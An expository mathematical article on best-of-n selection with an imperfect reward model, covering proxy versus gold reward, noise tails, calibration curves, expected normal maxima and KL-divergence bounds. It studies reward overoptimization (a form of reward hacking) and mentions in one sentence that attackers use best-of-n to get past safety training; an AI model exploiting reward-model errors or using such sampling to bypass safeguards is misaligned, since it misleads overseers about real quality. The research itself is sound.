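# Best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward: how much of the proxy gain is real

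## Choosing the best of n samples with an imperfect score

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model independently writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring program scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model here as a reranker, whereas in ordinary training it would be the objective.

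*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes a typical use of best-of-n selection. The researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, write 16 answers to each prompt, ranked the answers by a reward model's scores, and graded the top one as the model's reply. The method requires sixteen times as much generation but no training, which partly explains its popularity. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists some less obvious uses, such as Meta training Llama 2 on the winning answers and attackers using best-of-n to get past a model's safety training.

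The score contains errors, so picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose errors raise their scores. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. Drawing more samples raises the winning score, but it also gives large errors more chances to determine the winner. How much of the increase in score is an increase in quality?

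### Proxy, gold and noise

The proxy reward, P, is the score used to select a sample, and the gold reward, G, is the true quality that P stands for. In ordinary use nobody observes G, so experimenters substitute a measure they trust more than P. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. For mathematics or code, G can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

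The noise Z is the difference between the two, so that P = G + Z. Written like that the equation is bookkeeping and always holds. It turns into an assumption only when someone adds a claim about Z, for instance that it is independent of G. Here is a pool of four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Gold G | Noise Z | Proxy P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
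| D | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Best-of-4 returns B. Its proxy reward is 1.4 above the average of the four answers, but its gold reward is only 0.3 above, so about a fifth of the apparent improvement is real. Answer A was the best of the four but was not selected because of a chance error in the proxy. In general, the gain is the expected reward of the selected answer minus the expected reward of a single random answer. The proxy gain and the gold gain are this difference measured in proxy reward and gold reward, and they may not be close.

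The usual measure of how well a proxy tracks the gold reward is their linear correlation, rho. For best-of-n, rho has to be computed over answers to the same prompt, because selection only compares those answers. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with gold rewards averaging +1, and half are hard, averaging −1. A reward model's scores have the same two averages, but within each prompt its scores and the gold rewards vary independently, each with standard deviation 1. The correlation is 0.5 over all answers pooled together but zero within each prompt, so best-of-n gives no expected gain in gold reward at any n.

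The numerical example used throughout has a gold reward with standard deviation 1 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.6 between gold and the proxy score P. If P is gold plus independent noise, its variance is 1/0.36, or about 2.78. The noise therefore has a variance of about 1.78 and a standard deviation of 4/3, a third larger than gold's.

### Light tails, heavy tails and log-concave noise

What the correlation leaves open is how often very large errors occur, and since selection takes a maximum, large positive errors matter out of proportion to their number. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. Noise has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. In other words the chance falls more slowly than every exponential. A light tail falls at least as fast as some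 exponential. Three kinds of noise with the same standard deviation of 1 behave very differently far out:

| Noise | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 10^23 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

The first two are light and the third is heavy. With Student-t noise, an error twice as large is only about eight times rarer.

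Strictly speaking, no language reward model can have a heavy-tailed score distribution, because it accepts texts of limited length and so can produce only finitely many scores, which must have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range. This seems sensible, though it makes the label a matter of degree in practice.

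Another useful condition is that the noise is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never bends upwards. For normal noise the log-density is a downward parabola, for Laplace noise it is two straight lines meeting at a peak, and for uniform noise it is constant over the range and minus infinity outside it. Student-t noise is not log-concave, because its log-density flattens out in the tails. All log-concave noise has light tails, but not all light-tailed noise is log-concave. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −3 and +3 has light tails, but it is not log-concave because its density dips in the middle.

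### Only ranks matter

Best-of-n uses the proxy reward only to rank answers, so multiplying every score by ten or exponentiating it doesn't change which answer wins. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which orders all answers correctly is therefore always optimal for best-of-n, however distorted its scale. The paper also shows that in reinforcement learning, where the size of the score matters, such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. Exponentiating normal scores makes them log-normal, which is heavy-tailed, without changing any selection, so a heavy tail in the scores proves little by itself. The tail that matters is that of the noise, on a scale where P equals G plus independent noise.

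Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the proxy scores, so we can replace each score with its quantile u, the fraction of the model's answers to that prompt that score lower. An answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. The calibration curve Q(u) is the expected gold reward of an answer at quantile u. If there are no ties, a random answer's quantile is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

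Now draw n answers. A given answer, at quantile u, wins if the other n−1 all fall below u, which happens with probability u^(n−1). There are n answers that could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), and the expected gold reward of the selected answer, V(n), is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Khalaf and colleagues gave this formula for best-of-n with separate proxy and gold rewards. If Q is replaced by the quantile function of the proxy score, the same integral gives the expected proxy reward of the selected answer. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) uses this form. For answers from many prompts, the formula holds for the average reward, with Q averaged over prompts.

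As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1, with about 63% of it in the top 1/n of quantiles and about 95% in the top 3/n. The result of best-of-n selection therefore depends mostly on the calibration curve near its top 1/n.

A made-up curve shows how much can hang on that. Let gold be correctness, and let answers in the bottom 90% by proxy score be right half the time, answers between the 90th and 99th percentile 80% of the time, and answers in the top 1% only 30% of the time, perhaps because some odd format fools the reward model. The integral gives

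V(n) = 0.3 + 0.5·0.99^n − 0.3·0.9^n.

A single random answer is right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy rises to 58% with best-of-4 and peaks at 67% with best-of-19. It then falls to 56% at n = 64 and 48% at n = 100, which is worse than no selection, and settles at 30% by n = 1,000. Yet repairing the top 1% would raise the average correctness of the model's answers only from 52.5% to 53.0%, so a test that averages over all answers would barely detect the defect. Such tests can still be informative. In *RewardBench 2*, benchmark score and best-of-16 performance had a correlation of 0.87 across reward models, although the best of sixteen samples usually falls outside the top 1%.

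*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much a fault confined to the highest scores can change best-of-n results. If two calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ, their best-of-n curves differ by at most nδ times the range of the gold reward. For correctness, which ranges from 0 to 1, any fault in the top 0.1% can change best-of-16 by at most 1.6 percentage points.

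An experimenter who has K answers to a prompt, with gold rewards for all of them, can compute the expected best-of-n reward for every n up to K without drawing more answers. The answer ranked j-th from the bottom by proxy score wins a random draw of n from the pool with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), where C counts combinations. The expected reward is the average of the gold rewards weighted by these probabilities. The pool gives no guarantee for n above K. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve there is another whose best-of-n values match the first curve's as closely as desired up to K, but eventually fall back to the average reward of a random answer as n grows.

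### When can the gold curve turn down?

The shape of Q limits the shape of V. Gui and colleagues derive this from the value of one more sample. The new answer changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, and it then collects whatever rise or fall in Q lies between the two. A given level u lies between them when the first n answers are all below u and the new one is above it, which has probability u^n·(1−u). So

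V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n·(1−u) dQ(u),

where dQ is the rise (or fall) of the curve at u. The weights are never negative. If Q never falls, every term is zero or positive, and expected gold reward never falls with n.

The second half of the result is that V has no more turning points than Q, and may have fewer. In the example above, Q has two steps, up by 0.3 at the 90th percentile and down by 0.5 at the 99th, so adding one more sample to n changes V by 0.03·0.9^n − 0.005·0.99^n. The positive term shrinks faster because its step is at a lower quantile, so once the difference turns negative, at n = 19, it stays negative. The general proof covers any number of rises and falls, using the argument behind Descartes' rule of signs (a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign).

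If the curve has a single peak, sampling can stop at the first n where one more sample does not help, because no later sample will. This rule may fail for a curve averaged over prompts, which can have several turning points if easy prompts peak early and hard prompts peak late.

Khalaf and colleagues made the stronger claim that for any bounded gold reward, the best-of-n curve changes direction at most once. That is wrong. One counterexample is a calibration curve Q whose slope at u is (u − 0.5)(u − 0.95), so that Q rises to the median, falls until the 95th percentile, and then rises again. Integrating gives an expected gold reward that rises until n = 3, falls until n = 35, and rises from there on. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about sign changes to a function that varies with n, while the theorem requires a fixed function. The best-of-n curve does have a single peak whenever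 Q has one.

### Measuring how hard the selection is

Researchers often plot gold reward against a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over selected answers of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. In quantile terms selection multiplies the density at u by n·u^(n−1). The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

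KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| n | Median quantile of the winner | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.958 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.99999 | 10.00 |

Gao and colleagues used the budgets in the last two rows, the smaller to guess a formula for their curves and the larger to test it. The larger budget takes sixty times the computation and adds about four nats of KL divergence.

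Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Its divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. If no answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so with 16 samples and no answer likelier than one in a million, it is under 0.0005 nats. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition at small n, but short ones, such as a bare number, may not.

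The formula does not depend on how good the proxy is. A reward model that ranks answers by a rule unrelated to quality produces the same divergence as a perfect one, but no gold gain. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using divergence to compare the two methods.

### Three meanings of "keeps rising"

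People say that true reward "keeps rising" with n and mean at least three different things.

The weakest guarantee is that V(n) never falls as n grows, so an extra sample takes more computation but never lowers expected quality. This holds whenever the calibration curve never falls. V(n) can still plateau, though. Gui and colleagues prove that with a bounded gold reward and independent Laplace noise, V(n) rises to a level above the average gold reward but below the maximum and stays there.

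A stronger claim is that V(n) rises to the top of the gold reward's range as n grows, or without limit if the range is unbounded. This claim concerns only the highest-scoring answers, because V(n) tends to the value of Q at its upper end. V(n) can still fall along the way, since a calibration curve can dip around the 95th percentile and still finish at the top. Kwa and colleagues studied a closely related limit, in which one keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds an ever higher threshold. Depending on the tail of the noise, expected gold reward either grew without limit or returned to the average of an unselected answer.

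The third meaning is that V(n) grows in proportion to the square root of log n. The largest of n normal scores grows at this rate, and so does the gold reward when proxy and gold are jointly normal. This growth is slow, since going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises the square root of log n by about a quarter. A gold reward with a ceiling cannot keep growing this way, even under normal noise, where the first two meanings both hold. Gui and colleagues show that its distance to the ceiling instead falls like one over the square root of log n when gold rewards spread continuously up to the maximum.

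## How fast the highest proxy score grows when scores are normal

Suppose the proxy scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of n scores then averages μ + σ·a_n, where a_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The average proxy gain is therefore a_n standard deviations. In the running example, σ is 5/3 and a_16 is about 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the proxy score by 2.94 on average.

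The exact value is an integral,

a_n = n ∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(n−1) dx, with x running over all real numbers,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. This is the formula for V(n) from the previous section with the normal quantile function in place of Q. For n = 2 it comes to 1/√π, about 0.56. There is no simple formula for general n, but a computer evaluates the integral easily. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) does it in a few lines of Python, for the gap between the highest and lowest draw, which is 2·a_n by symmetry. The integral gives numbers without showing why they grow so slowly, and for that two bounds are more useful.

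### An upper bound from the moment generating function

The upper bound uses only one fact about the normal distribution, which is that the average of e^(tX) is e^(t²/2) for a standard normal X and any t > 0. This average, as a function of t, is called the moment generating function of X. M is the largest of the n draws. The argument has three steps.

1. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential (Jensen's inequality). Hence e^(t·a_n) is at most the average of e^(tM).
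2. The largest of n positive numbers is at most their sum. So the average of e^(tM) is at most n·e^(t²/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a_n ≤ (log n)/t + t/2. This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n), which gives

a_n ≤ √(2 log n).

The second step is loose because it counts all n draws when only the largest matters. This is also why the proof doesn't need independence. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025), which sets out the proof in this form, states the bound for any n normal variables, independent or not. The expected maximum is lower when the scores are positively correlated, as they might be if a system writes several answers that continue from the same opening paragraph. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the expected maximum is √(1−r)·a_n, or 71% of a_n when r is 0.5. *On the cover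 time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks, notes that independent normals asymptotically come closest to reaching the bound.

### A lower bound from the score that one draw in n exceeds

Let b_n be the score that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n. On average, one of n draws lands above b_n, so the maximum should be near b_n. For every n, a_n is at least b_(n+1).

The winner's average score is at least b_(n+1), the normal score at quantile n/(n+1). The winner's quantile averages n/(n+1), and the function that turns a quantile into a normal score curves upwards above the median, so Jensen's inequality would give this bound directly if winners always came from the upper half. To handle winners from the lower half, we use the fact that a winner at a low quantile v is never likelier than one at 1−v. We can therefore match all the probability at v with an equal amount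 at 1−v. The two scores cancel and the two quantiles average one half, so moving both to the median changes neither the average score nor the average quantile. Every winner is then at or above the median, and the inequality applies.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares a dozen ways of computing a_n, mistakenly lists b_(n+1) as an upper bound. At n = 100, b_(n+1) is only 2.33, while a_n is 2.51.

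To see how b_n grows, we need the size of the normal tail. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding x is close to φ(x)/x. Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

x²/2 + log x + ½·log 2π = log n.

If we drop the second and third terms, x = √(2 log n), the same as the upper bound. So both bounds have the same leading term, and the ratio of a_n to √(2 log n) tends to 1. Putting this first value of x into the log x term gives x² ≈ 2 log n − log log n − log 4π, and therefore

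b_n ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)).

The maximum lands a little above b_n on average. The extra amount is about γ/√(2 log n), where γ = 0.577... is Euler's constant, for a reason that comes with the maximum's distribution below. Altogether,

a_n ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 log n)).

*On the cover time of the emerging giant* gives this expansion with an error of order 1/log n and credits the proof to Harald Cramér.

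*Representative Action Selection* quotes a cruder lower bound that holds for every n without approximation: a_n ≥ √(log n)/√(π log 2), or about 0.68·√(log n). It is exact at n = 2 but gives only 1.45 at n = 100. Together with the upper bound of 1.41·√(log n), it shows that a_n grows at the rate √(log n), up to a constant factor, for all n.

### How far off the leading term is

| n | b_(n+1) | a_n | Three-term formula | √(2 log n) | Excess of √(2 log n) over a_n |
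|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.56 | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 33% |
| 64 | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.40 | 2.88 | 23% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.51 | 2.56 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 3.85 | 3.87 | 4.29 | 11% |

Harter (1961), in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, traces the study of these expected values back to a problem that Francis Galton posed and Karl Pearson generalised in 1902. A table on a University of Washington site, which stops at n = 39, gives 0.56419, 1.02938 and 1.76599 for n = 2, 4 and 16, and these match the third column. For larger n, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives an expected range of 5.015 at n = 100, and a_n is half of that, 2.51. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*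 fits a_n with (0.2069·log log n + 0.942)^4 for n up to 10^8. This formula is within 0.01 of the third column from n = 64 upwards.

The leading term, √(2 log n), is a poor approximation to the expected maximum at any n that people use. It is too high by a third at n = 16, about a fifth at n = 100 and about a tenth at n = 10,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected maximum of ten billion draws as 6.447, and √(2 log n) is still 5% too high there. The relative error shrinks very slowly, roughly like (log log n)/(4 log n). *Sharp fixed n bounds and asymptotic expansions for the mean* recommends against using √(2 log n) to approximate the mean unless n is enormous, and these figures support that advice. The term is still useful in proofs that need only an upper bound.

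With the two corrections, the error drops to 2% at n = 100 and 1% at n = 1,000. Below n = 16 the corrected formula is still inaccurate, because log log n isn't large there (at n = 2 it is negative). Blom's formula is a better shortcut for small n. It approximates a_n by the standard normal score at quantile (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25), and is within 0.03 of the exact value in every row of the table.

### How much the winning score varies

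The chance that all n draws fall below x is exactly Φ(x)^n. Let x = b_n + y/b_n, a score slightly above or below the one-in-n level b_n. Near b_n, the normal tail falls off almost like an exponential with rate b_n, so a single draw exceeds x with probability about e^(−y)/n. The chance that none of the n draws exceeds x is therefore about (1 − e^(−y)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−y)) as n grows.

That limit is the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed to the right, so unusually high winning scores are more common than unusually low ones. Its mean is γ, the source of the Euler-constant term in a_n. Its standard deviation is π/√6, or about 1.28, so the winning score has a standard deviation of about 1.28/b_n, which shrinks slowly as n grows. The fitted formula in *Accurate approximation* gives values for this standard deviation of 0.83 at n = 2, 0.43 at n = 100, 0.35 at n = 1,000 and 0.30 at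 n = 10,000.

As n grows, the highest score becomes larger and more predictable. With 1,000 answers to a prompt, it is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, give or take about a third of a standard deviation.

The Gumbel limit gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation of the highest score. At n = 1,000, dividing 1.28 by 3.09, the score that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, gives 0.415. Dividing instead by the leading term, √(2 ln n) = 3.72, gives 0.345. Both are legitimate versions of the same limit. The true value is 0.351, so the second estimate is closer, but only by luck, since it uses the cruder approximation.

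Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, proved that this slowness is unavoidable. He measured the error as the largest gap between the true probabilities and those given by the Gumbel limit. Even with the best possible choice of centre and scale, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of samples. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) reports that Hall proved an upper limit of 3/log n for the gap. At n = 1,000 that limit is about 0.43, which is very weak for a difference between probabilities.

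*Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) shows that most of the error comes from replacing the normal tail with an exponential one. With the textbook centre and scale, this error is of order (log log n)²/log n, which is worse than Hall's best rate. Treating the number of draws above a high score as a Poisson count adds an error of order (log n)/n, which is negligible at n = 1,000.

This matters less for best-of-n because the exact distribution function of the maximum, Φ(x)^n, is easy to compute. The limit is useful for explaining why the spread shrinks. A calculation that assumes the Gumbel form at n = 16 or n = 100 should be checked against the exact distribution.

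### What each further gain costs

The expected maximum passes 1 standard deviation above the mean at n = 4, 2 at n = 28, 3 at about n = 440, 4 at about n = 18,500 and 5 at about 2 million. Going from 1 to 2 standard deviations therefore takes 7 times as many samples, and the next three steps multiply the total by 16, 42 and 109.

Since a_n is never more than √(2 log n), reaching a gain of g requires at least e^(g²/2) samples. Going from g to g + 1 multiplies this minimum by e^(g + 1/2), and that factor is itself multiplied by e, about 2.7, with each further unit of gain. The true factors are somewhat larger, because the normal tail is thinner than e^(−x²/2) by a factor that grows with x.

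Each doubling of n raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. Going from 2 answers to 4 adds 0.47 standard deviations, going from 16 to 32 adds 0.30, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 0.19. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-n on mathematics and reasoning questions with up to 512 answers per prompt. With normal scores, the expected maximum of 512 answers is about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, and raising it by one more standard deviation would take over forty times as many answers. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 and 60,000 answers, for which the expected maxima are 3.24 and 4.27 standard deviations.

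These costs apply to the proxy score and are the same for a good reward model and a bad one.

### A limit on every selection rule

Best-of-n is only one way to favour high-scoring answers. One could also accept answers at random with a probability that rises with their score, or retrain the model. All of these replace the model's own distribution of answers with another one. If rewards under the original model are normal with standard deviation σ, no method that moves the distribution by KL nats can raise the expected reward by more than

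σ·√(2·KL).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a proof of a few lines. Its main ingredient is an inequality that holds for any function f of the answer: the average of f over selected answers is at most KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^f over the model's ordinary answers. (This is Jensen's inequality again. Rewrite the average of e^f over ordinary answers as an average over selected ones, weighted by how much likelier each answer was before selection. The logarithm of that average is at least the average of the logarithm, which is the average of f minus KL.)

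Now let f be t times the reward's distance from its ordinary mean μ, for some t > 0. Over ordinary answers the reward is normal, so the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2), and the inequality becomes

t · gain ≤ KL + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2·KL).

The algebra is the same as in the proof of a_n ≤ √(2 log n), with KL in place of log n. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root dependence to 2016 work by Russo and Zou on selection bias in data analysis, where an analyst who reports the most striking of many results faces a similar problem. The proof uses normality only to calculate the average of e^f, so the bound also holds for any reward whose exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution with the same σ.

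For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, as the previous section derived. This makes it possible to compare the gain with the most that any method could achieve at the same divergence:

| n | KL (nats) | Limit √(2·KL) | a_n | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 94% |
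| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 3.85 | 95% |

Best-of-n achieves over nine-tenths of the largest gain possible at its divergence for every n, and that share approaches 100% as n grows. The entropy bound is also a better estimate of a_n than √(2 log n), because the divergence is smaller than log n. At n = 100, the entropy bound is 7% too high, while √(2 log n) is 21% too high.

One way to reach the limit exactly is to multiply each answer's probability by e^(t·reward) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For normal rewards, this shifts the reward distribution up by tσ² without changing its shape. The KL divergence is t²σ²/2, so the gain is σ·√(2·KL).

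Best-of-n falls slightly short because it narrows the distribution as well as shifting it. A pure shift of 3.24 standard deviations, the gain at n = 1,000, would take only 5.25 nats, while best-of-1,000 uses 5.91. The other 0.66 nats come from narrowing the standard deviation of the winners' scores from 1 to 0.35, which doesn't raise the average. The loss is small in practice, and best-of-n doesn't require choosing t or knowing the scale of the scores.

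The bound also applies to the gold reward, as long as gold is normal over the model's answers, because the proof doesn't require the reward in the bound to be the score used for selection. In the running example gold has a standard deviation of 1, so no method with the same divergence as best-of-16 can raise expected gold by more than 1.92, even if it ranks answers by gold itself.

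## Jointly normal rewards: how much of the proxy gain is real

On average, the highest of n normal proxy scores lies a_n standard deviations above the mean. The quality of the answer with that score depends on how gold and proxy vary together. The simplest assumption is that they are jointly normal over the model's answers to a prompt, meaning that every weighted sum of P and G is normal. This is stronger than each being normal separately.

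Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of each reward, and split the gold reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder e:

G = μ_G + ρ(σ_G/σ_P)·(P − μ_P) + e.

This is the ordinary regression of gold on proxy, and its slope ρσ_G/σ_P is the one that leaves e uncorrelated with P. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so e is independent of P, with mean 0 and variance σ_G²(1 − ρ²). Best-of-n selection uses P and nothing else, so the winner's e is an ordinary draw that averages zero. The winner's P averages μ_P + σ_P·a_n. Substituting that into the regression gives

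proxy gain = σ_P·a_n, and gold gain = ρσ_G·a_n.

In the running example (σ_G = 1, ρ = 0.6, σ_P = 5/3) the gains are:

| n | Proxy gain | Part that is gold | Part that is noise | Gold gain of a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.94 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.40 | 1.94 | 3.46 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 6.42 | 2.31 | 4.11 | 3.85 |

The gold gain and the proxy gain are both fixed multiples of a_n, so their ratio is the same in every row. Under this assumption, more sampling does not make the score less trustworthy, because the noise and the quality in the winning score grow in proportion.

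### Order statistics and sheep

Statisticians worked this out decades ago. When pairs are sorted by one variable, the other variable's value in each pair is called the concomitant of the sorted one. The gold reward of the best-of-n answer is the concomitant of the largest proxy score. *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family* (Scaria, 2003) credits the idea to a 1973 paper by H. A. David, which used the same regression as above, and to a paper by Bhattacharya that reached it at almost the same time.

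The formula for V(n) as an average of the calibration curve also has a precedent. According to Scaria, Yang proved in 1977 that the expected companion of any order statistic equals the expected value of the regression curve at that order statistic, whatever the curve's shape. Under joint normality the curve is a straight line, so averaging it requires only the mean of the highest score.

Breeding is a standard application, in which a breeder picks the rams with the best measurements to improve the wool of their offspring. In the textbook formula, the response to selection is the product of three numbers: the selection intensity (how many standard deviations above average the chosen animals measure), the correlation between the measurement and the animals' genetic value, and the standard deviation of genetic value. If the breeder keeps only the animal with the best measurement out of n, the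 intensity is a_n and the response is ρσ_G·a_n.

The last of the three factors is easy to overlook with language models. The gold gain is proportional to how much the model's own answers differ in quality, so a model whose answers are all equally good gains nothing even from a perfect scorer. The spread also affects the correlation. Suppose the standard deviation of gold in the running example falls from 1 to 0.5 while the noise stays at 4/3. The correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and the gold gain at n = 16 falls by more than two-thirds, from 1.06 to 0.31. A correlation measured on one model's answers therefore may not carry over to another's, even if the reward model's errors are the same size.

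### Three fractions that are easy to confuse

"How much of the gain is real?" has at least three reasonable answers in the running example: 36%, 60% and 100%.

The 36% is the gold gain divided by the proxy gain, which is the regression slope ρσ_G/σ_P. When the noise is independent of gold, the covariance of P and G is the variance of G, so ρ = σ_G/σ_P and the slope equals ρ². If the proxy score rises by 2.94, the expected rise in gold is 36% of that. Breeders call the same quantity heritability, treating the effects of the animals' environment as the independent noise.

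The 60% is the gold gain divided by what a perfect scorer would have gained from the same n answers. A perfect scorer gains σ_G·a_n, so the fraction is ρ, at any n and on any scale. According to Scaria, Nagaraja and David used this kind of ratio in 1994 to judge screening procedures. Scaria also describes a 1962 estimator for it. To compute the estimate, one scores a batch of answers with both rewards, subtracts the gold reward of the proxy's bottom answer from that of its top answer, and divides by the range of gold rewards in the batch. The result estimates ρ and needs only a ranking from the proxy. A single prompt gives a very noisy estimate, so in practice one would average over many prompts.

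The 100% comes from changing the units of the score, by replacing each proxy score P with the gold reward it predicts, μ_G + ρ(σ_G/σ_P)(P − μ_P). The new score is calibrated, so answers scoring 1.5 have an average gold reward of 1.5. Its standard deviation is ρσ_G, or 0.6, so the proxy gain at n = 16 is now 1.06, and all of it is real. The ranking of the answers has not changed, so best-of-n returns the same answers.

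| Scorer, at n = 16 | Correlation | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gold ÷ proxy | Share of a perfect scorer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold plus independent noise | 0.6 | 2.94 | 1.06 | 36% | 60% |
| The same, scores multiplied by 10 | 0.6 | 29.4 | 1.06 | 3.6% | 60% |
| The same, calibrated | 0.6 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 100% | 60% |
| A weaker scorer, calibrated | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 100% | 30% |

The last row shows why the ratio of gains is a bad way to choose between reward models. The weaker scorer's predicted gain is entirely real, but its answers improve on random selection by only half as much as the stronger scorer's. The ratio is useful for correcting a reported score, since a developer who announces an improvement of 2.94 reward points needs to know that only 36% of it is real. A developer choosing which scorer to buy needs to know how much each improves the true reward, which for the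 stronger scorer is 60% of the gain a perfect scorer would give.

Calibration also changes how the noise, meaning proxy minus gold, relates to gold. For the calibrated score, the noise is −e, which is independent of the score and has a correlation of −0.8 with gold in the running example. Very good answers therefore get scores that are too low on average, and very bad ones get scores that are too high. So a reward model's noise can be independent of gold on one scale but not on another, even though both scales select the same answers.

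### The variance-ratio identity

Gao and colleagues proved the independent-noise case as a lemma, to interpret their measured curves. If gold and noise are independent and both normal, then the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score c is

E[G | P = c] = E[G] + (c − E[G] − E[Z]) · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(Z)).

The formula follows from the slope of the regression of G on P, which is their covariance divided by the variance of P. The covariance is Var(G), because the noise is uncorrelated with G, and the variance of P is Var(G) + Var(Z), so the slope is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(Z)). In the running example this is 1/(1 + 16/9), or 0.36. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that selection pressure divides between gold and noise in proportion to their variances. The two middle columns of the first table show this split, with 36% of each proxy gain in gold and 64% in noise.

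Their lemma also covers non-normal noise if it is very small, never further than δ from its mean. The argument explains where the loss comes from. Let gold and noise have mean zero. An answer with score c has gold c − z and noise z for some z, and the likelihood of each split is the density of gold at c − z times the density of the noise at z. Above the mean, the gold density falls as gold rises, so a positive z pairs with a more common gold value than a negative z of the same size. High scores therefore contain positive noise on average. To first order, the expected noise is Var(Z) times the rate at which the logarithm of the gold density falls at c. For normal gold that rate is c/Var(G), so the expected loss is c·Var(Z)/Var(G), which agrees with the variance ratio when the noise is small.

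This second case is an approximation for a fixed score as δ shrinks. It can't hold at every score for a fixed δ, because the ratio formula implies a loss that grows with c, while bounded noise can never account for more than δ. If gold has standard deviation 1 and the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula is certain to overstate the loss once the winning score passes 6.5, which would take billions of samples. For ordinary values of n, the formula is fine in this example.

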